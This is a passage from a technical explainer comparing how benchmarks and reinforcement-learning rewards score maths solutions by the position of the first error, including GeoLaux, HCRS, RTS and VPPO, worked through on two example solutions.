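$$Q = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, e^{-i/n}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-i/n}}$$

The judge is told to score each step "solely on its own validity", which amounts to follow-through labelling: a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake still counts as correct. In a six-step solution, step 2 carries 20.6% of the total weight and step 5 carries 12.5%. The raw score is therefore 0.79 for A, whose only error is at step 2, and 0.88 for B, whose only error is at step 5.

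Fu and colleagues chose this function to fit three principles. The weights should decrease with each step, in line with their argument about ability. The curve should be convex, meaning it falls faster at the start than at the end. And it shouldn't fall too fast, because the later steps of a long problem still matter.

They considered three other functions, and the table compares them on the pens problem. Its last two columns apply the same stretching formula, described below, to every function. The equal-weights row is only for comparison.

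| Weight of step *i* | Share of step 2 | Share of step 5 | First weight ÷ last | Final score, A | Final score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Cosine, $\cos(\pi i/4n)$ | 18.4% | 15.1% | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Exponential, $e^{-i/n}$ (chosen) | 20.6% | 12.5% | 2.3 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Straight line | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Proportional to $1/(i(i+1))$ | 19.4% | 3.9% | 21 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

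They rejected the cosine because it falls slowly at first and faster later, and the straight line because it falls at the same rate throughout. The last function has the right shape but falls too fast. It puts 58% of the weight on step 1 of a six-step solution, which leaves only 42% for the other five steps combined.

The chosen weights decrease fairly gently. The first weight divided by the last is $e^{-1/n}/e^{-1} = e^{1-1/n}$, which is always less than *e* (about 2.72). This ratio is 2.3 for six steps and 2.6 for 24, the length of the longest reference solution in the benchmark. The straight line is steeper overall, with a ratio that is always 3.

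The convexity is also slight. In a 24-step solution, the weight falls 1.5 times as much between steps 2 and 4 as between steps 12 and 14. If the weights followed the estimate of one mistake in *k* steps, the ratio would be 21. So the weight falls faster over early steps, as the ability argument implies, but the effect is much smaller than that argument implies.

Weights can also rise with the step number. *P2S* (2026) does this to give a model room to explore at first, and *STEP* (2026) found that later steps were better predictors of whether the answer would be right.

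### The stretch matters more than the weights

Almost all of the raw scores fell between 0.6 and 1, which made models hard to tell apart. Fu and colleagues therefore stretch them with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flattens out towards −1 and 1:

$$\text{PQS} = \tanh\big(3.5\,(Q-1)\big) + 1$$

PQS stands for Process Quality Score. A flawless solution still scores 1, and a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.11. Solution A drops from 0.79 to 0.38, and Solution B from 0.88 to 0.59.

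Most of that drop doesn't depend on the error's position. With equal weights, a single wrong step out of six would still leave a score of only 0.47. The stretch is steepest near a perfect score, so the first mistake lowers the score more than additional ones do. Losing the first fifth of the weight lowers the final score by 0.60, and losing another fifth lowers it by only 0.28. The stretch therefore acts as an extra deduction for having any error, similar to the flat part of the HCRS deduction.

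Fu and colleagues chose the factor of 3.5 by comparing several values. With a factor of 1, the scores stayed between 0.61 and 1, and with 2.5 the lowest score was still 0.24. A factor of 5 spread the scores further but left little difference between the weaker models.

The paper's worked example, a three-step solution with a wrong middle step, has a final score of 0.34, but the formula with a factor of 3.5 gives 0.19. A factor of 2.5 would give roughly 0.34, so the example may be left over from an earlier version. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should check which factor the code uses.

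### GeoLaux's process-quality results

On a 0–100 scale for process quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6, o4-mini 81.1, and GPT-4o 20.4. On a subset of 330 problems, o3 scored 86.0. Some models with extended reasoning still scored low, including o3-mini at 27.2 and QvQ-72B at 21.0. These are all older models, so the results are more useful for seeing how the score behaves than for ranking current systems.

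The process-quality score captures differences that a count of flawless solutions would miss. Claude 3.7 and QvQ-72B had similar shares of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong step, 10.9% and 11.4%, but Claude 3.7's process-quality score was 35.4 and QvQ-72B's was 21.0. If each flawless solution scored 100, Claude 3.7's flawed solutions averaged about 27 and QvQ-72B's about 11, so Claude 3.7 evidently got more right in its flawed solutions.

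The same calculation helps show whether low scores come from early or frequent mistakes. GPT-4o's flawed solutions scored about 15 on average. In a six-step solution, a single mistake leaves a score of at least 31, even at the first step. So if GPT-4o's solutions were about as long as the reference solutions, which average 6.5 steps, its low score must come largely from multiple mistakes per solution. A single mistake could produce such a low score only in a much shorter solution.

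### Comparing the formulas

| | Linear rule | HCRS first-error penalty | GeoLaux weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | relative to length | absolute step number | relative to length |
| Errors that count | first critical error | first error | all errors |
| Largest possible deduction | 1 point out of 10 | 5 points out of 10 | almost the whole score |
| Loss for A, out of 10 | 0.8 | 4.8 (constant hazard) | 6.2 |
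| Loss for B, out of 10 | 0.3 | 4.2 (constant hazard) | 4.1 |

The row showing which errors count covers only the position rule. In HCRS and the human marks, later errors still lower the part of the score based on the steps.

All three formulas reverse their ranking of A and B if the solvers calculate the cost first. The linear rule then deducts 0.67 from A and 1 from B, and HCRS with a constant hazard deducts 4.6 and 5.0. The GeoLaux scores become 0.46 for A and 0.31 for B.

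The formulas also differ in how the penalty changes with solution length. If a solution with a single mistake at step 3 has 24 steps instead of six, the deduction under the linear rule rises from 0.67 to 0.92, because the mistake comes relatively earlier. The HCRS deduction stays the same. The loss under GeoLaux falls from 0.54 to 0.20, because one step is a much smaller part of the whole.

Fu and colleagues found that the first mistake tended to come between steps 2 and 5, and that this didn't change much as problems got longer. So whether a model seems to get worse on long problems can depend partly on which formula the benchmark uses.

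### Counting position twice

A first-error penalty is easiest to justify with follow-through labels, because without the penalty A and B would score the same. With strict labels, such as those the judge instructions in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) specify, an early mistake has usually lowered the score already. If a grader then deducts more because the error came early, the error's position lowers the score twice.

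In a chain where each step depends on the one before, the overlap with the linear rule is exact, because the strict average out of 10 is

$$10 \times \frac{k-1}{N} = 10 - 10P$$

where *P* is the linear penalty. The labels have already deducted ten times *P*, and adding the penalty makes it eleven times. In the ReasoningMath-Plus instructions, where steps are worth 7 points, the loss would go from 7*P* to 8*P*. The extra rule has the same effect as making the steps worth slightly more.

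The pens problem isn't a pure chain, but the overlap is still large:

| Score out of 10 | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through labels | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Follow-through, linear penalty | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Follow-through, HCRS penalty (constant hazard) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Strict labels | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Strict, linear penalty | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Strict, HCRS penalty (constant hazard) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

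Strict labels alone give B a much bigger lead than either penalty does. In the last row, A would score −1.5, but HCRS has a minimum of zero, which reduces B's lead. This minimum can hide the differences that the penalty is supposed to show. For example, in a six-step chain with strict labels and a constant hazard, a chain whose first error is at step 1, 2 or 3 always scores zero.

The GeoLaux weights, even without a separate penalty, would cause the same trouble with strict labels. A's score would fall from 0.38 to 0.02, and B's from 0.59 to 0.33. Fu and colleagues avoid this by having the judge assess each step on its own.

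HCRS probably doesn't avoid it. Its judge accepts a paraphrase of a reference step, but the solution has to reach the same intermediate result. Solution A has 47 packs where the reference has 45, so step 3 would probably fail even though the division is right.

A grader could deliberately count position twice, using strict labels to capture the damage an early mistake does to later steps and a penalty to reflect what the mistake suggests about ability. But the grader should then choose how much each part counts. In the pens problem, the labels account for 3.3 points of B's lead and the linear penalty for 0.5, which may not be the intended balance.

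It also helps to record which errors are inherited from earlier steps. *AudioProcessBench* labels each inherited error as a propagated error of the same type as the original. A grader with such labels can either exclude the inherited errors and then apply a first-error penalty, or count them and drop the penalty.

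## How does scoring by the length of the correct opening work?

A grader can also drop every other part of the score and keep only the position of the first error. The grade is then the length of the correct opening as a share of the whole solution:

$$C = \frac{k-1}{N}$$

A flawless solution scores 1. For any other solution, *C* is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the linear penalty with the same *N*. The linear penalty takes off at most one point out of ten, but with this score the position of the error determines the whole grade. Solution A scores 1/6, or 0.17, and Solution B scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the solvers calculate the cost first, A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.

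### Two close relatives

The grading prompt in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* uses this formula, but the labels in its error-detection task are slightly different. They run from 0 to 10 and depend on the length of the text rather than the number of steps. For a wrong solution from *ProcessBench*, the label is

$$R = 10 \times \frac{|s_1| + \dots + |s_{k-1}| + \tfrac{1}{2}|s_k|}{|s_1| + \dots + |s_N|}$$

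where $|s_i|$ is the length of step *i*. Half of the wrong step counts too, so the label marks the middle of that step. If all steps are equally long, A gets 2.5 and B gets 7.5. But suppose A's solver writes 50 words for the first step and 10 for each of the others. The label rises to 5.5, although the mistake is the same and comes at the same step.

Predicting these labels is hard. NeoBERT, a small language model trained on them, learned to guess within a narrow range. Its agreement with the true labels was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 with a detailed prompt. Yet their squared errors were much closer, at 1.01 and 0.81. Always guessing the average would give 1. First errors tend to fall near the middle of the text, so a guess in the middle is rarely far off. Tests of an automatic version of this score should therefore measure whether it ranks solutions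 correctly, as well as its average error.

Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, use *k*/*N* instead. They train small models to solve problems through a fixed set of actions, including calls to a calculator. They use the position of the first error to study how the models fail, but not in the training reward. An error at the last step already scores 1, the most a flawless solution could score, so they average over wrong solutions only.

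| Score, six equal steps | A | B | Error at step 1 | Error at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opening, (*k* − 1)/*N* | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 |
| *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* label ÷ 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| *ARCHER*, *k*/*N* | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |

For the model Falcon-H1R-7B on grade-school problems, the average position was 0.38 before training, 0.51 after training on example solutions, and 0.64 after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning had become more durable. But the average is hard to interpret because it covers only failed solutions. Over the same training, errors in understanding or planning fell from 12.3% of all solutions to 4.8%, while errors after a correct calculator result barely changed, from 5.4% to 4.9%. So the average rose largely because there were fewer early failures. If training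 had removed the late failures instead, the model would also have improved, but the average would have fallen.

### Work after the first error

None of these scores gives credit for anything after the first error. The four steps after the error in Solution A are valid, but it would still get 0.17 if they were nonsense. The final answer doesn't affect the score either.

The number of later steps does affect the score, though, because *N* includes them. If A's solver had given up right after the slip, the solution would have two steps and score 1/2, three times its actual score. If the solver had instead noticed the slip, added a line to fix it and reached the right profit, the solution would have seven steps. A grader who takes the first false step as *k* would give it 1/7, or 0.14, the lowest of the three scores.

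Both problems have easy fixes. ReasoningMath-Plus takes *N* from the reference solution, so stopping early does not raise the score. If only critical errors count, the repaired solution has no counted error and scores 1.

### Why training needs to tell wrong answers apart

The correct-opening score is more useful for training language models, because it can separate wrong answers that would otherwise all get zero.

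In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a reward, and an algorithm then makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and each one gets the usual reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. GRPO then compares the responses with each other:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

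A positive advantage makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. If one of four responses is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others each get −0.58.

If all four solutions are wrong, they get the same reward and GRPO sets every advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, which is probably one of the harder ones. The same would happen with a group consisting of Solutions A and B.

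### A reward for getting further

*Spectral Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the correct opening to break these ties. A stronger model, such as o4-mini, reads each wrong response sentence by sentence alongside a reference solution and looks for the first clear mistake. The share of the response before that mistake is its Reasoning Trajectory Score (RTS), which is the correct-opening score measured by length. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on its RTS.

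Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, give the reward for a wrong answer as

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \cdot \text{RTS} + \gamma)}$$

Here β must be negative for longer correct openings to receive higher rewards. The exponential is in the denominator, so a positive β would make the reward fall as the opening got longer.

The original paper has exactly this problem. It prints the exponent as β(RTS − γ) and requires both constants to be positive, which would pay A more than B. A revised version from March 2026, retitled *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, puts a minus sign in front of β and uses β = 10 and γ = 0.5. With those values, and steps of equal length, the pens solutions get:

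| | RTS | Reward as first printed | Reward as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Solution B | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The revised curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In a 24-step solution, moving the first error from step 12 to step 14 raises the reward 16 times as much as moving it from step 2 to step 4. For GeoLaux, Fu and colleagues instead wanted scores to differ most among the earliest mistakes. Chen and colleagues deliberately flattened the low end of the revised curve, partly so that small errors by the judge would matter less.

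They use this reward only when every response in a group is wrong, and only for the first three passes through the training problems. Across four models and nine mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved the most, from 63.7% to 65.4%. These were the best results after tuning. In repeated runs with a weaker judge, the same model averaged 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

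### Treating the opening and the rest differently

The RTS reward still applies to the whole response. In a group of just A and B, B gets an advantage of +1 and A gets −1, so training makes B's wrong cost more likely and A's correct first step less likely. Liu and colleagues designed their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), to avoid this.

They first checked whether wrong responses contain anything worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening averaged 34% of the steps. They also had a model write 32 full responses to each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students. They then cut the wrong responses at the first error and had the model continue each correct opening 32 times. The model solved eight problems this way that it had failed in all 32 full attempts,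 and only one problem was solved in a full attempt but in none of the continuations.

This supports the idea that correct openings are useful, but the comparison is uneven because a problem with 32 wrong responses could get up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 full attempts. 1,024 fresh attempts might also have solved some of the eight problems.

VPPO works as follows:

1. The model numbers its steps as it writes. If the answer is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and the first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
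2. Every token before the error gets a value of 0.5, and every token from the error onwards gets 0. In a right answer, every token gets 1.
3. VPPO averages the values within each response, and then across the group. It subtracts this group average from each token's value to get the token's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

For a group of A and B, with equally long steps, the response averages are 0.08 and 0.33, so the group average is 0.21. The methods then give these advantages:

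| | A, step 1 | A, steps 2–6 | B, steps 1–4 | B, steps 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RTS reward | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| VPPO | +0.29 | −0.21 | +0.29 | −0.21 |

VPPO encourages both correct openings and discourages both mistakes. It also discourages A's step 5, which calculates the cost correctly, because it treats all steps after the first error the same.

If the group also contained two right answers, its average would rise to 0.60 and the correct openings would get −0.10. Liu and colleagues keep such negative values when they train base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions. For an instruction-tuned model, they raise the negative values to zero, arguing that its openings are better and need more protection.

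VPPO also withholds the bonus from the last part of the correct opening, over a stretch as long as the question, because models learned to split their work into many short steps.

### Did it work?

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks, with 16 responses per question. They compared VPPO with GRPO, the RTS reward, and a method they call Mixed, which bases 80% of the reward on the average step score and 20% on whether the answer is right.

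| Average accuracy, % | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Mixed | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| RTS reward | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO beat ordinary GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Part of this gain comes from not dividing by the standard deviation, which also helps GRPO. VPPO's lead over GRPO with the same change is 1.0 to 1.5 points. With the division restored, VPPO reached only 35.9% on the 8B model, below GRPO.

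More than two-thirds of the 8B model's gain over GRPO comes from one contest, HMMT February 2025, where its accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The tables have no error bars, so the consistent improvement across three models is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

VPPO also helped when a model could make many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 8B model solved 59.9% of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at least once with VPPO, compared with 53.3% with GRPO.

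Two other ablations, both on the 4B base model, varied details of the reward. Rewarding the whole correct opening, without withholding anything at the end, reduced the average from 35.4% to 34.4%. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 the average fell to 33.0%, below GRPO. If a wrong answer with a good opening gets nearly as much reward as a right answer, the model has less incentive to finish the problem correctly.

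The poor results for the RTS reward call for some caution. Liu and colleagues asked Chen and colleagues by email for their constants, and report β = −10 and γ = 20. With these values, the formula Liu and colleagues print gives B a reward of about two millionths and A about a hundred-millionth. The constants in the revised paper would correspond to β = −10 and γ = 5. In a group with no right answers, dividing by the standard deviation would bring the tiny differences back to a normal size, but the curve would no longer flatten out for long openings. If the experiments used γ = 20, they didn't test quite the same reward as the one in the revised paper.

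### Is an early error worse, or just useful to locate?

VPPO, the more successful method, hardly penalizes an error for being early, so the training gains from rewarding a correct opening are weak evidence that early errors deserve heavier penalties. In the pens example, the tokens of A's early mistake and B's late mistake get the same advantage, −0.21. A has more discouraged tokens in total only because more of its text comes after the mistake. The RTS reward, which depends directly on the error's position, did worse than VPPO on all three models and worse than GRPO on two.

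The shortened bonus makes the score depend somewhat on the error's position again. A correct opening shorter than the question earns nothing, so a solution like A would probably get no credit for its first step. Liu and colleagues introduced this to stop models from splitting steps, not because they considered early errors more serious.

Their theoretical argument also depends on locating the error. They consider a problem with *H* steps and two options at each step, where only one path leads to the right answer. With 20 steps, a model that chooses at random finds that path about once in a million attempts. If only the final answer counts, the model learns nothing until then, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as $2^H/H$. If the score also shows how far each attempt was correct, the model can learn the first step, then the second, and so on, so the number of attempts grows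 roughly in proportion to *H*. A wrong choice at step 19 ruins the answer as surely as one at step 1, so the improvement comes entirely from showing where the path went wrong.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument with two steps, but they assume that a correct step never follows a wrong one. Solution A's step 5 is a counterexample. Because their model excludes such steps, we can't use it to judge whether they deserve credit.

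A direct test would compare two training runs that use the same error detector, with a reward that depends on the error's position in only one of them. Neither paper reports such a test. Chen and colleagues mainly compare their method with GRPO, which gives all wrong answers the same reward, so any sensible ranking of wrong answers might have helped. Mixed is the closest to a ranking that ignores position. It did worse than GRPO, but it also changes the rewards for right answers and gives correctness only a fifth of the weight.

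Chen and colleagues say that their method may help less when responses go wrong very early. That makes sense if the benefit comes from reinforcing correct work, since these responses contain little of it. An early error then limits what a model can learn from the response, but that isn't a separate reason for a grader to mark the mistake more harshly.

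## Does agreement with human graders show that the penalty is right?

Training gains from the correct opening are weak evidence on whether early errors should be penalized more, so the penalty needs other support. For HCRS, Zheng and colleagues offer evidence that its penalties bring automatic scores closer to human marks. They also present their data on where models first go wrong as support for the design.

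### The comparison with human marks

The human score is the average of the three annotators' marks, and the comparison covers all 2,100 solutions.

Zheng and colleagues used these scores to test two automatic graders, Gemini 3 Pro and the process reward model they had trained on Gemini's labels. In this test, both graders were given the problem and the correct answer but not the reference steps. The paper compares each grader's plain average of step labels with the same average after HCRS's length and first-error penalties.

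The measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other explains.

| Correlation with human scores, averaged over models | Plain average | With both penalties | Gain in variation accounted for |
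|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 0.604 | 0.633 | about 3.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.637 | 0.642 | about 0.6 points |

The penalties helped for most, but not all, of the 14 models. The paper gives no margin of error. With 2,100 independent solutions, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.013, which is more than twice Gemini's gain. The difference between two correlations on the same solutions usually has a smaller standard error than that, so Gemini's gain may be real, but it's tiny.

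### Some of the agreement is built in

The annotators were instructed to deduct 1 − (*k* − 1)/*N* for the first critical error, so they didn't decide for themselves whether early mistakes matter more. A score that also penalizes early errors more heavily will therefore tend to agree with them.

Suppose six solutions to a six-step problem each have a wrong answer and a single mistake, at step 1 in the first solution, step 2 in the second, and so on. Before the first-error deduction, the annotators would give all six solutions 5.8 points. Afterwards the scores would range from 4.8 to 5.6, entirely because of the deduction rule. With a constant hazard, the HCRS penalty also changes by equal amounts from step to step. Apart from rounding, the correlation between the deduction and the penalty would be 1, even if all three annotators thought position was irrelevant.

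The built-in part is limited, because human scores also vary for other reasons and the annotators' deduction is never more than 1 point out of 10. But the gains are small too. As a rough illustration, suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the first-error deductions have one of 0.4, and the deductions are unrelated to the rest of the score. The deductions would then account for 0.4²/3², or 1.8%, of the variation in human scores. That is more than Gemini's entire gain and half of the process reward model's. The paper doesn't report these standard deviations, so the true share could be larger or smaller.

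The comparison also adds both penalties at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the first-error penalty. The length penalty has a counterpart in the human grading too, because annotators could deduct up to one point for repetition.

Even if the first-error penalty alone raised the correlation, the error's position might contribute little to the gain. With a constant hazard, HCRS takes at least 4 points from any six-step solution that contains an error and nothing from one that doesn't. Solutions with errors often have wrong answers, and the annotators give those solutions none of the 3 points for the answer. A flat deduction for having any error might therefore have raised the correlation just as much. Separate runs with only the length penalty, only a flat deduction, and only the part that varies with *k* would show how much each contributes.

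Zheng and colleagues also fitted the scoring rule to human preferences by trying combinations of parameters on a held-out validation set and keeping the values that gave the best correlation. This is a sensible way to set parameters, but it makes the later agreement with human graders weaker as independent evidence. How much weaker depends on whether the validation solutions overlap with the 2,100, which they don't report. They chose Gemini as the judge for a similar reason, because HCRS scores built on its labels matched the human scores best.

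### A judge without the reference steps agreed better

In its normal form, HCRS uses a judge that compares each step with the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues compared this version with Gemini's scores when it saw only the correct answer, using a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between paired scores}}{\text{average squared gap if scores were paired at random}}$$

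A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when one grader is consistently harsher. If the annotators give four solutions 3, 5, 7 and 9 points and an automatic grader gives them 0, 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, but kappa is only 0.53 because the average squared gap is 9, compared with 19 for random pairing.

The judge agreed with human graders more without the reference steps (kappa 0.608) than with them (0.436). Even the much smaller process reward model, which also works without the reference steps, reached 0.568. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a judge without the reference is more flexible, as humans are, about valid solutions that use different steps.

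Expert comments in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describe a similar problem with AI-written marking schemes, which typically gave partial credit for steps along the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official marking scheme instead gave credit based on how strong a bound the contestant proved.

But flexibility can't easily explain the whole gap, because the ReasoningMath-Plus annotators themselves marked how many reference steps each solution covered. HCRS may be too harsh. Its two penalties took roughly 3 points off the models' average scores, while the annotators could take off at most 1 point for the first error and 1 for repetition. The correlations fit this explanation. A constant difference in harshness doesn't affect correlation, and the paper reports nearly equal values, 0.64 for the reference-guided scores and 0.639 for the judge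 without the reference. Harshness probably doesn't explain the whole gap either, since the judge without the reference did at least as well on two measures based only on rank order.

Comparing kappa before and after the penalty is applied would be more informative than comparing correlation, because a penalty of up to 5 points could improve the ranking of solutions and still move their scores further from the human marks.

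### The hazard schedule can only slope one way

Zheng and colleagues describe their analysis of first errors as a way to "empirically validate" the penalty, but the formula would have penalized early errors at least as heavily as late ones whatever the data had shown. This can be proved in a few lines, though the paper doesn't include the proof.

Let $h_k$ be the hazard at step *k*, so that the cumulative hazard is $H(k) = H(k-1) + h_k$. Before scaling, the penalty for a first error at step *k* is

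$$p(k) = 1 - \frac{H(k-1)}{H_{\max}}$$

Moving the first error one step later changes it by

$$p(k+1) - p(k) = -\frac{h_k}{H_{\max}} \le 0$$

because a hazard is a probability and can't be negative. The penalty can therefore fall or stay level as *k* increases, but it can never rise. After step 25 it is zero, which doesn't change the direction.

The curve falls because of the minus sign, and the data determine only how steeply it falls at each step. Someone who believed that late errors were worse could use the same hazards with $H(k-1)/H_{\max}$ as the penalty and get a curve that never falls.

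Suppose, as an extreme case, that no solution goes wrong in the first four steps, half go wrong at step 5, half of the rest go wrong at step 6, and none go wrong later. The deduction is then 5 points for a first error at any of steps 1 to 5 and 2.5 points for one at step 6, so errors at steps 1 to 4 get the full penalty even though the data contain none.

### Common errors aren't always damaging errors

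The hazard measures how often solutions first go wrong at a step, not how much harm those mistakes do. The benchmark that Zheng and colleagues cite in support of penalizing earlier errors has the same limitation. Pandit and colleagues found that models tend to make errors in the middle of their solutions, after a few correct steps. Their counts also use strict labels, so one mistake can cause several later steps to be counted as wrong.

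To find how many answers are lost through first errors at a given step, we need to multiply two quantities:

$$\text{answers lost} = \text{number of first errors at that step} \times \text{chance that such an error ruins the answer}$$

The table returns to the 100 invented solutions from the explanation of hazard and adds invented chances of ruin.

| Step of first error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
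| First errors | 10 | 9 | 27 | 18 | 12 |
| Chance of ruining the answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Answers lost | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| HCRS deduction | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Step 3 has by far the most first errors, but they are less likely to ruin the answer than those at steps 1 and 5. Multiplying the frequency of first errors at each step by their chance of ruining the answer would help a developer decide which step to improve first. A grader who wants to penalize errors according to the damage they do needs only the chance of ruin, because a solver's mistake does no more harm when other solvers often make it too. In this example, an error at step 5 is two and a half times as likely to ruin the answer as one at step 3, yet HCRS deducts only a third as much for it.

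### Does the schedule measure danger survived?

A defender of HCRS could drop the claim about damage and argue only that the schedule rewards getting through steps where other solutions fail. On this reading, $H(k-1)/H_{\max}$ is the share of the usual danger that a solution got through before its first error. In the invented data, that share is 8% for a first error at step 2 and 72% for one at step 5. The penalty is the remaining share. The direction of the curve then needs no support from data, because getting through more of the danger is better by definition.

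Survival analysis gives this reading some support. Suppose a model's hazard at every step is the usual hazard multiplied by some fixed number, which is above 1 for an error-prone model. When hazards are small, a standard estimate of that number is

$$\frac{\text{number of solutions with an error}}{\text{total cumulative hazard that the solutions faced}}$$

where each solution's hazard counts up to and including the step of its first error, or up to the end if it has none. If one model always goes wrong at step 2 in the invented data, its estimate is 1/0.20, or 5. A model that always goes wrong at step 5 gets 1/1.20, or 0.83. These hazards are a little large for the formula, but it captures how much more error-prone the first model seems. Cumulative hazard is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing models over many problems.

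This defence supports a measure of how far models usually get, but it doesn't imply that an early mistake is worse than the same mistake made later. Like the ability argument in general, it leaves out everything after the first error.

### What would a fair test look like?

In a fair test, graders would mark solutions without any rule about position, and other people would record *k* separately. An analyst would then check whether marks rise with *k* among solutions with the same number of similarly severe mistakes and the same result for the final answer.

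A cleaner version could use the pens problem, with one group of graders marking Solutions A and B in their original order and another group marking them with the cost calculated first. The mathematics is the same, but B's mistake moves from step 5 to step 1. If B's average mark drops, the graders are responding to position itself. If it doesn't, any gap between A and B must have another cause, such as the number of later steps that each mistake makes wrong.

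Such a test would need many graders, because free marking is noisy. In Moore's (2016) *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four mathematicians marked seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on five of the seven. They had to judge how serious each error was and what the student had been thinking. A range of 3 points among four people suggests a standard deviation of around 1.5. A study would then need roughly 140 independent marks for each version to reliably detect a half-point difference, which is the gap that the ReasoningMath-Plus instructions put between A and B.

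Model-written solutions may make this harder. In *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), human examiners marked models' answers to Chinese university entrance exams. The paper reports unusually high disagreement in over 32% of cases and attributes part of the difficulty to correct final answers that follow flawed steps.

A detailed marking scheme makes human grades less noisy. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues gave one to the experts who marked 435 model-written proofs, because they considered partial credit highly subjective without it. But a scheme can also fix in advance how many marks an early mistake loses, and the grades then mostly reflect that rule rather than the graders' own judgment.

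### Do suitable marks already exist?

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with 224 student solutions to 14 high-school exam problems and 224 model-written solutions to the same problems, all with expert marks and step labels. The marks are also consistent. When a second expert re-marked 50 of the student solutions, 82% of the marks were identical and none differed by 2 points or more.

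One student in this data replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x* in the second line of the simplification. The expert gave the solution 2 out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same mistake but gave 11, because it credited most of the later work as following correctly from the wrong function. The expert appears to have penalized an early error severely.

However, the marking scheme is cumulative. A mark of 3 points beside a line of the reference solution means that everything up to that line is correct, so the score already depends on how far the student gets before going wrong. The expert also treated the error as fatal because of the damage it did to the later proofs, which were about the wrong function. Of the 64 cases where Gemini's mark was at least 2 points from the expert's, 26 were mainly disputes like this one, about how severely to treat an error and whether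 to credit the work after it.

*StepMathAgent* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of 1,000 model-written solutions, but it calculates the "human" total score from the annotators' step labels with a formula. The formula gives zero to correct steps that rest on an earlier mistake, so it builds in a larger penalty for early errors.

*MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) avoids that problem but has no partial credit. Three experts in mathematics education identified the wrong steps in a set of 4,048 solutions from six university students. Each of the 998 incorrect solutions is labelled only as incorrect, so there is no mark to compare with *k*.

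The most promising candidate is probably the public dataset in *SAS-Bench* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses Chinese university entrance questions. Experts split each of its 1,231 mathematics responses into steps, scored every step and gave an overall mark. The annotation procedure that Lai and colleagues describe has no rule about position. An analyst could take the wrong solutions to longer questions and test whether the overall mark rises with *k* among solutions with the same number of wrong steps.

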